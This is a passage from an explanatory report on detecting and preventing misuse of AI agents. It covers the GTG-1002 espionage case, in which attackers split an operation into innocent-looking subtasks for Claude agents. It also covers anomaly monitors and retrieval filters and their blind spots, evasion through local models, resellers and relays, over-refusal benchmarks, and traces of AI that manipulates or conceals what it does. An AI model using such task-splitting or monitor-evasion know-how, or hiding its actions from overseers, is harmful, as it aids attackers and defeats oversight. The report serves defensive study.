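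Using forecasts to block actions made agents safer in some cases, but on the digital tasks the models had to process about six times as much text. It was also unclear how much of the benefit came from foresight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one model's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points and it completed fewer tasks. Some of the apparent safety therefore came from obstructing the agent, regardless of what the forecasts contained.

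### Small tasks in a large espionage campaign

The same problem has occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

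The group's software divided the operation into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, much like routine security testing, and the agents did not receive the wider context. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions, such as when to move from studying a target to breaking in.

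The operation was eventually detected because its activity was sustained. At its peak, it made several requests per second, faster than any human team could. This kind of signal takes time to accumulate, and by then some of the harm may already have happened.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it found them. The group had already breached some organisations by then, though the detection may have come before it breached others on its list. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its report leaves out anything the group did with other models or by hand.

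### What 832 banned accounts reveal

One successful investigation can't show which signals usually distinguish dangerous users. Guru, Moix and Klein (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026) looked for such signals in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because there was enough detail about what the users had done.

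The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists attackers' methods and helps security teams compare cases. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, the help the model could give and the actual or potential impact. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

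The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if the attackers had not changed.

In this data, the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, although security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a mark of a capable attacker. The typical account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number and several low-risk ones used more than 30. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number explains about 7 percent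 of the variation in the scores. It also differed little by skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

Counting techniques failed because a model can supply techniques that a user has never learned. Counting also ignores how the techniques fit together. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let the AI link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next with little human input. The catalogue has no entry for that behaviour, so a count cannot include it.

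The stage of the attack was more informative. The strongest marker of high risk was using AI for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But an attacker who is moving through a network has already broken in, so this marker gives that victim little warning. Preparatory work, such as writing malicious software, comes earlier and was far more common. However, the highest-risk and lowest-risk users in this sample did it at about the same rate, so it did little to identify the most dangerous ones.

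We also can't learn from the study how many attackers Anthropic misses. Suppose these 832 were all the accounts it caught. If another 80 went undetected, the company caught about 91 percent of the total, and if 8,000 did, it caught about 9 percent. The data on the banned accounts would be the same in both cases. Undetected users may also behave differently from detected ones, which may be why nobody noticed them.

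The sample contains no harmless accounts for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate how many innocent customers a rule based on the study's findings would flag. A professional security tester, for example, might also use 16 techniques.

### Looking for unusual behaviour instead

Anomaly detection software learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of misuse, so it could reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has seen before, which a list of known bad behaviour cannot do.

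Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, is a recent example for business agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses simple statistical models to scan all activity and pick out unusual sessions. The second, which takes more compute, examines those sessions, determines whether something is wrong and explains why in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls and the values the agent supplied. Each finding has a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly.

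The system looks for tool misuse, abuse of access rights, failures that spread from one agent to another, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* notes that the system works alongside a separate tool that looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation.

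The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but it also does not delay a harmful action while the analysis is running. It requires the customer to record the agent's prompts and responses, which many logging systems leave out by default.

Pogorelec's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) gives an example of what the first layer might notice. A user asks an inventory agent to list products 100 at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent makes no errors and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The deeper analysis has to determine whether the user is copying the company's data or just preparing a stock report.

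Anomaly detection works best when an agent has a narrow job. One common measure is the number of standard deviations between a session and the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the session's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much sessions usually vary. Suppose an inventory agent makes 10 tool calls in an average session, with a standard deviation of 3. A session with 60 calls has a z of nearly 17 and stands out. Suppose instead that a general research agent averages 60 calls, with a standard deviation of 40. If the search for Dana takes 60 calls, its z is 0 and it doesn't stand out at all.

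Other measurements have the same problem, because a research agent visits different sites for every user and looks up named people as part of its normal work. Real systems use more than one measurement, and the language model in a later layer might detect a dossier about a private person. But the first layer, which uses little compute, chooses which sessions that model reads, and it may never choose Dana's. Selecting more sessions would help, though it would also take more compute and produce more false alarms.

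Detection also depends on the choice of baseline. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, the documentation for a competing product, says the software sets each agent's normal range from the last 30 days of activity, so any misuse already under way in that period becomes part of the normal range. A provider could instead compare each user's activity with that user's own past, which might reveal a sudden interest in one private individual. This would not work for new accounts, and the provider would have to keep a more detailed history of every other user.

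Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic. A firm that runs a research agent could write a rule against compiling a private person's home address and weekly routine. The rule would apply however common such requests were, but someone would have to anticipate the misuse. The firm could run the rule on past traffic, count the sessions it flags and check how many were innocent. But it couldn't tell how many harmful sessions the rule missed unless it already knew which past sessions were harmful.

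## Filtering what an agent retrieves

A monitor evaluates a run from steps the agent has already taken. Retrieval-time filtering can act slightly earlier, because it screens a query or its results before the results reach the model. If a filter had blocked the race results at minute 12 of the search for Dana, the harasser's summary would not have mentioned her Sunday runs.

### Where a filter can sit

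The agent found those results by querying a search engine and opening one of the pages it listed. Someone can run a check at each stage.

| Stage | What happens in the search for Dana | Who can check | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The agent sends Dana's name and "10K results" | Agent firm, search company | The words of the query and, for the agent firm, the instruction behind it |
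| Search index | The engine looks up the words in its stored copy of the web | Search company | Whether the page should be in the index at all |
| Ranked results | The engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts | Search company, agent firm | The addresses and extracts |
| Fetched page | The agent's software downloads the club's page | Agent firm | The full text |
| Model context | The software adds the text to the agent's working context | Agent firm, AI provider | The request, the page and everything the agent has gathered so far |
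| Next action | The agent looks for the school newsletter or writes its summary | Agent firm, AI provider, operator of the next tool | The proposed action, usually without its history in the tool operator's case |

Later checks can use more information. A search company that receives Dana's name and "10K results" can't tell a harasser from a friend who wants to congratulate her. But early checks take less computation, because a query is a few words long and a page may contain thousands.

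The simplest checks are allowlists, which name the only sites an agent may open, and blocklists, which name sites it may not. By late 2025, developers could give both OpenAI's and Anthropic's web search tools an allowlist, and Anthropic's tool also accepted a blocklist. A hospital can use an allowlist to keep its agent to medical journals. These lists do little for Dana, because the developer who builds the agent chooses them, and hardly anyone would think to block a running club's site.

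A search company can also remove a page from its index, which hides it from every person and agent that uses that engine. Google, for example, accepts requests to remove results that show someone's home address. But the page stays online, and other engines may still list it. Removing the club's page would also inconvenience the other runners, who use it to find their own times.

Classifiers can make finer distinctions. Some read only the query or only the page, while others read the page together with the user's request. If a classifier finds a match on the club's page, the software could block the page, delete Dana's line, pass the page on with a warning that it contains personal information, or let it through and record the match.

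*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, points out that readers can't tell from the label "redaction" what information remains in the text. If the filter deletes Dana's name but leaves her age, town and finishing time, somebody who knows her could still pick out her line.

### Protecting the user or protecting other people

Much of the published work on screening web pages is about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page to make an agent misbehave, for example by sending the user's files to a stranger. The user is the victim, and the filter looks for text meant to direct the agent.

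Dana needs protection from the user. The club's page contains no planted instructions, so even a perfect prompt-injection filter would let it through. A vendor's detection rate for malicious pages therefore does not measure how well its product would recognise a harmful search.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) note that safety research on tool use has concentrated on attackers who tamper with a tool, a document collection or a prompt. They instead studied what happens when the pages are real and unaltered, and some of them argue against what the user wants to do.

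### A model that never learned the material

Developers can try to make filtering retrieved text unnecessary by leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on the same amount of text. The baseline model's data was unfiltered, while the other models' data excluded documents related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

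The filtered models did much worse than the baseline on these questions, with little or no loss of general ability. They still scored below the baseline after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the researchers had removed.

The researchers then tested what happens when a model receives the missing information in its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book version, the model received only the question. In the open-book version, it also received the abstract, as if a search had found it.

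In *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the project it led, EleutherAI reports that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book version and close to the baseline in the open-book version. One relevant passage compensated for most of what the researchers had removed from training.

The open-book test was easier than real research because it supplied exactly the right passage, which an agent would have to find among misleading and conflicting ones. The models were also small, and weaker than other public models of their size. But more capable models are generally better at using the text they receive, so the result probably applies to them too.

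Another defence, circuit breaking, did lower the open-book scores. It uses additional training to disrupt a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it made models fail questions even when the answer was in the prompt. But in open-weight models, even further training on unrelated text can undo it. None of the defences withstood further training on the sensitive subject combined with an open-book passage.

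O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A provider could serve a model that lacks the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a database that supplies the knowledge only to trusted users. The provider would then check identity and keep a record at the point of retrieval, much as a chemical seller does with restricted products.

They acknowledge the objection that a person could use the same search engine without a model, so the model may add little to the danger. Later evidence suggests that it can add a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices complex biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks did not involve laboratory work, so the study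 doesn't show that the novices could have put their answers into practice. It does suggest that people often struggle to use information they could find themselves, and that models help them use it.

### The same model with and without search

Search also affects how often a model refuses. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused in SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents. In the last column, the models also had instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

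| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemma3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 |
| Average | 84 | 63 | 61 | 70 |

Refusals also fell on another set of harmful requests and on two sets of prompts that test for social bias. In further tests on the LLaMA model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and adding more documents made little difference. More accurate searches did not make the model less safe. On 250 harmless prompts, web access did not significantly change the LLaMA model's safety score. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to search and summarise may change the model's task from judging a request to completing it.

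Nawal and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 320 harmful requests, with and without a relevant retrieved web page. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7 percent without a page to 47.1 percent with one. They also scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
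| A relevant page that argued against the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that directly enabled it | 2.91 |

The third row is surprising because a page of warnings should discourage a model, if it has any effect. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in these answers were often not on the page. They attribute this to a relevant page activating related knowledge the model already has. The effect also appeared in six commercial models but was usually much smaller, between 0.07 and 0.61 points.

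Retrieval can therefore cause harm in two ways. It can supply facts the model lacks, as in the open-book test, and it can make the model more likely to reveal facts it already has. Filtering out dangerous pages mainly addresses the first problem and removing the knowledge from training mainly addresses the second, so the two defences probably work better together than alone.

Search makes some models less safe, but not all. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions. Search raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.9 to 11.2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The rate for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed little, going from 8.8 to 7.9 percent.

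Most of these models are now old, and more recent evidence is mixed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five software packages that turn a model into a science agent. They counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2 percent of direct requests on its own and to between 2 and 72 percent inside the packages. None of the packages raised the rate for the newer GPT-6-Luna on direct requests, but all five raised it under deliberate attack. The packages add instructions, scientific tools and repeated model calls, so we can't tell how much of the change came from retrieval.

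### How much filtering helps

Zhan and colleagues compared filters with SafeSearch, a method that trains the agent itself. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent that they had trained only to answer questions accurately. One filter skipped any search with an unsafe query, and another removed unsafe documents from the results. SafeSearch rewarded the agent for safe queries and for answers that were both safe and helpful.

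| Version of the agent | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmful answers on a broader set of 919 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36.3% | 32.4% |
| Unsafe queries blocked | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| SafeSearch training | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The trained agent remained about as accurate on ordinary questions. A smaller model improved less, from 63.5 to 15.0 percent on StrongREJECT.

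The comparison is somewhat unfair to document filtering because the agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably contains few pages that a filter should remove. A filter would have more to remove on the open web. Still, these models often gave harmful answers without any search, and filtering retrieved pages cannot prevent that.

A classifier's performance also depends heavily on what it reads. Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier. When it read only the page, it flagged 39.4 percent of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act. When it read the page together with the user's harmful request, it flagged 86.1 percent of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When a neutral instruction replaced the request, it flagged only 35.0 percent of the same pages. Most of the signal was therefore in the request. A search company never receives the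 request, so it would have to filter pages using weaker evidence.

Retrieved text can distract a classifier, so a classifier may do worse when it reads everything together. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9 percent of cases on average, and 72 percent of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes.

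The two results are compatible because adding the request to a page gives the classifier the user's purpose, while adding a page to an already harmful request mostly adds text that makes the harm harder to detect. A cautious firm could check the request alone when it arrives, then check each page together with the request, and act if either check finds a match. This would catch more harmful runs but also raise more false alarms.

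### What filtering costs

False alarms are the biggest drawback of filtering for people doing legitimate work. Nawal and colleagues also tried Llama Guard 3 on finished answers. It reduced the share of harmful answers from agents to 5.1 percent but wrongly flagged 21 to 25 percent of acceptable answers, and few customers would tolerate losing that many.

Biologists already have this problem with refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, in groups of three that described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across models. A third of the prompts concerned harmless proteins, so the strictest model must have refused more than four fifths of those.

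A high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. Weidener and colleagues measured judgement with Youden's J, which rises when a model refuses risky prompts and falls when it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at recognising risky prompts. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that the models followed a few standard templates rather than reasoning case by case. These results concern prompts, but a filter on an agent's queries would interrupt similar work if it had similar judgement.

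One refusal can stop an entire project, because each step of an automated design process needs the output of the previous step. If a filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a 20-step process hits at least one block is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

An error rate that looks small for one query would therefore interrupt a third of these projects.

Strict filters can still miss real hazards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software and found that refusals depended on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. As a result, models could refuse legitimate tasks that contained alarming words, and they missed many hazards.

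Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a more precise boundary. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 test prompts, which fall into three tiers. A model should refuse any general user who sends one of the 249 prompts about potential catastrophes. Answers to the 149 prompts about other sensitive research should be available to verified scientists. The remaining 144 prompts cover ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects, and a model should always answer them. A retrieval filter could use the same tiers, provided someone verifies the scientists and keeps their status up to date.

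Delay and extra computation are easier to manage. If a classifier takes half a second per page, an agent that opens 40 pages one after another loses 20 seconds, which hardly matters in a 40-minute run. Checking three pages would add 1.5 seconds, which would be more annoying in a chat that normally answers within five seconds. The computation needed to read a text is roughly proportional to the model's size, so an 8-billion-parameter classifier adds about 8 percent to the computation a 100-billion-parameter model needs to read the same page.

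Filters can save most of that by first checking documents against a list of words. When O'Brien and colleagues screened their training data, about 92 percent of documents passed this check and needed no classifier. The whole screening process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. A word list works for biology because dangerous material there tends to contain unusual terms. It would not work for Dana, because the club's page consists of names and running times.

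### Combinations, private search tools and edited pages

The staff page, the race results and the school newsletter are each harmless on their own, so a filter that examines one page at a time would let all of them through. Checking every combination is impractical, because forty pages form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A classifier can read the whole working context, but the dangerous combination appears only when the agent retrieves the last piece. Results from She and colleagues also suggest that the other pages might distract the classifier. When the user states the aim openly, comparing each new page with the instruction gives an earlier warning.

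Some deployers supply their own search tool, such as an index of company files or a specialist database. The AI provider's list of permitted sites then has no effect, because the provider does not run the search. The provider still receives any page that the deployer's software adds to the prompt, so it can check the page then. But it can't remove anything from the index or see results that the software discarded. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI provider receives the prompt.

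Pages can also change after somebody has checked them. A search company might check the club's page in April, and the club might add the runners' home streets in May. A filter can avoid this problem by reading exactly the text that the model is about to receive. To save time, it can store a hash of each page and reuse its verdict until the hash changes. But a filter that also considers the request has to judge the same page again for each new request.

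### Is a blocked retrieval a warning sign?

A block at minute 12 would come 48 minutes before the harasser posts the dossier, leaving enough time for an automatic response and perhaps a quick human one. But a block is a precursor signal only if the software reports it to someone. A filter that silently drops the race results keeps one fact out of the dossier but doesn't alert anyone to the person compiling it.

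A block is also weaker evidence about the user than a refused instruction, because the agent chose the query. Zhan and colleagues describe how an agent given a request about a crime may look up court cases to explain the legal consequences. Likewise, an agent with an innocent task might open an unsuitable page its user never wanted. A reviewer therefore needs to see the instruction beside the block.

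Because harmful requests are rare, most alarms from even an accurate filter would be false, as they are for monitors of whole runs. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 488 harmless pairs, but that sample is too small to show that it would avoid this problem. Several blocks in the same run would help less than several independent blocks, because they usually share a cause.

Safer agents also send fewer searches that a query filter would block. Zhan and colleagues' agent searched in response to 68.6 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT before SafeSearch training and 4.9 percent afterwards. This clearly improves safety, but it leaves a query filter with very little to record. The search company doesn't see the requests the agent refuses, so any warning has to come from the agent firm or the AI provider.

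In biology, how a person responds to a block may be more informative than the block itself. Under a scheme like BioTIER's, a scientist who needs the material can apply for verified access by giving an employer and a purpose, which the provider can check. Dana's case has no comparable procedure, because there is no licensing system for looking up a former classmate.

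## Warning signs that parties other than the AI provider can see

Monitors and retrieval filters work only if a company receives the agent's requests and is willing to check them. If the man searching for Dana ran an open-weight model on his own laptop, there would be no such company. His instruction, the pages the agent read and the finished dossier would all stay on that laptop. Resold access poses part of the same problem. A reseller buys or steals access to a hosted model and sells it to others. The AI provider still receives every prompt, but under the reseller's account.

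On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), NCSC officials said attackers were combining automated software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2026 that locally run models can drive software that spreads itself between computers.

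Open models are good enough for much of this work. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The evaluators found it competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at most about two months old, on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling modified models and AI-powered hacking services.

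Modified models also refuse less often. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had altered to weaken their safety training. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe prompts, and the altered versions with 80 percent. Even if a model running on a private laptop did refuse, the refusal would not alert anyone.

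Resold access removes fewer signals than a local model does, because the provider can still recognise a harmful prompt and block it. But requests from many customers arrive mixed together, so cross-session monitoring may treat them as coming from one very unusual user. The reseller may know who its customers are, but an illegal business has little reason to report them.

### What remains visible

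An agent that uses the internet still deals with other organisations, wherever its model runs.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The pages requested, the time and the connection's address | The instruction and the visits to other sites |
| Search company | The words of each query, and an account or connection | The instruction and what the agent did with the results |
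| Cloud company that rents out processors | The customer, the bill and the computing load | The prompts and outputs |
| Company that hosts an open-weight model for others | The prompts, the outputs and the customer's account | The person behind a business customer's account |
| Employer | Programs and connections on its own devices and network | Anything on personal devices |
| Payment firm | The payer, the payee, the amount and the time | The exact goods and their purpose |
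| Supplier of regulated goods | The goods, the customer and the delivery address | The research that came before the order |

A company that hosts an open-weight model is an AI provider, so it can run the same checks as OpenAI or Anthropic. A cloud company that only rents out processors normally can't read what its customers run on them. It does have customer records, which are useful because the strongest models don't fit on a laptop. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, which most people would have to rent.

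When the harasser runs the model at home, the agent's page requests come from his own connection. The running club's web host then records an IP address that police could trace to him, a signal that hosted agents remove. The host still has no reason to find the visit suspicious.

Payment records are a limited warning sign. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce five million tokens a day for about $75, a bill that would not stand out at most companies. A local agent that reads free pages produces no bill. When there is a payment, the payment firm may know that a customer paid a chemical retailer but not whether the customer bought a precursor or drain cleaner.

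The target of an attack often sees it most clearly, but late. The NCSC's officials pointed out that attacks at this speed and scale generate a lot of "noise", activity that defenders can record and track. But defenders may have little time to use this information. An agent took about 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in a case that the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference.

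### How a website can recognise an agent

Websites receive so many automated requests that automation is no longer suspicious in itself. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, but it also sells tools for managing agents, so it gains if site owners worry about agents.

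The simplest agent identifier is a line of text in the request, but any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, adds a cryptographic signature:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

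The operator computes a signature s = Sign(private key, m), where m is the signed part of the request. The website then computes Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. A yes means that someone with the operator's private key signed the request.

Signing requests is voluntary. Meunier and Major (2026) describe the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The September 1 version is a working-group document and not yet a finished standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 of them, the developers had not documented any default practice of disclosing that the agent was an AI. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. More operators may sign now, but *FP-Agent*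 (2026) points out that a voluntary system is ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves.

Low adoption also makes a missing signature nearly useless as a warning sign. Suppose 3 percent of harmless agent requests carry a signature and no harmful ones do. An unsigned request is then only 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. If 90 percent of harmless requests carried a signature, the ratio would be a more useful 10. Both figures assume that nobody misuses an agent that signs its requests, but if the harasser uses ChatGPT Agent, the running club receives a valid signature.

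### An honest identifier does not reveal purpose

From the signature, the club could learn that OpenAI's agent had fetched the page, but not who sent the agent or why. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that prevent a server from seeing the user. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a scripted program can use the same authenticated identity, so the identifier does not prove that an AI model took part.

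One partial remedy is a code for each user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. If the code stays the same between visits, a social network could also notice one user's agent returning to the same few profiles, which would restore a signal from the manual search for Dana. The network would still have to ask the agent firm for the user's name.

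*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) goes further and proposes that each request declare the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent. The user's identity would be valuable to an investigator if the website could verify it. The declared intent would be much weaker evidence, because the sender supplies it. The harasser's agent and a reunion organiser's agent could both truthfully declare that they were looking up a former classmate. Naming users on every site would also seriously harm the privacy of innocent people. Somebody who asks an agent about a disease may not want each medical website to receive their name.

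Websites can also judge an agent by its conduct. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) notes that identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour. The company is introducing continuous checks on whether the bots it has verified respect each site's stated preferences and slow down when asked. These checks protect sites from badly behaved bots, but an agent could pass them all while compiling a dossier on Dana, because opening a few public pages at a reasonable pace harms none of the sites it visits.

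### Detecting agents on company laptops

An employer, unlike a website, can examine the device itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces Agent Detector, a free Windows program that looks for AI agents an employer has not approved. Once an hour, it reads information that Windows already holds about running programs, network connections, installed software, settings and recent use. It compares this information with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of model services.

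Many employees write their own agents, which have no product name to look up. For these, the main rule looks for a program that is in contact with a known model service and has also started a shell, which is a program that carries out typed commands. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and records the finding for the security team. It does not read prompts or files, or block anything.

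Canale and Soulis argue that the first sign is essential because ordinary software often behaves just like an agent. They call such a program a behavioural twin. For example, a script that contacts a library of software packages and then runs commands shows the same pattern of activity as an agent that contacts a model and then runs commands, and only the identity of the remote service distinguishes them.

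They tested this on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three that behaved much like the agents. The agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model responded. The table shows what each method flagged in at least three of five runs.

| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
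| Scripting program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user's rights | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator's rights | 11 | 0 |

Administrator's rights did not cause the one miss. That agent connected only now and then, and the scans happened to fall in the gaps.

These figures overstate the program's performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes in earlier rounds of the same test, and each scan came within seconds of the agent starting. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Although none of them set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would matter in a large firm, where a thousand laptops each running eight scans a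 day would produce about eight false alarms daily.

Timing is a bigger weakness. Some model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program can identify a connection to them only while Windows still stores the name behind the address. In the tests, Windows kept the name for at most one to five minutes. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans run at random moments detected an agent that connected intermittently.

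Suppose the search for Dana runs for 40 minutes on a work laptop, using a home-made agent of this intermittent kind. An hourly scan has a two-in-three chance of falling within the run, and if it does, a 15-in-40 chance of detecting the agent. The overall chance of detection is therefore about 25 percent. A commercial agent would be much easier to find, because traces of its installation and recent use remain on the laptop after the run.

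Resold access can also escape detection here. Agent Detector relies on a catalogue of addresses that belong to model services. It missed an agent that reached its model through a relay, a server that passes requests on, because the relay was not in the catalogue. Canale and Soulis also found errors in their own catalogue while writing the paper.

A correct detection is still only weak evidence of misuse. Canale and Soulis designed the program mainly for well-meaning employees who want to work faster and may not know that a policy exists. An alert gives the employer a device, a user and an approximate time, but not what the employee asked the agent to do. Those details would help an investigator who already had a reason to look.

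Hourly records also form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis note that European data protection law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring. French firms with at least 50 employees must also consult their works council before introducing it.

### Traces that anyone can look for

Researchers outside these companies have only public or partly public information. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, assessed how useful that information could be. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, open-source intelligence and digital investigation. They studied loss of control over AI systems, not human misuse. The first three columns below give the traces they considered and their ratings. The last column is a judgement of how much each trace would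 help detect human misuse.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use against human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High | Low, because people who misuse an agent seldom publish the record |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High | Some, but often visible only afterwards |
| Network traffic to companies that run models | Medium | High | Some, but it shows use and not purpose |
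| Plausible explanations that conceal what an AI is doing | Medium | High | Low, because the user is the one with something to hide |
| Unexpected connections or copies spreading between systems | Low, or high with regulators' access | High | High for cyberattacks |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium | Low for individuals |
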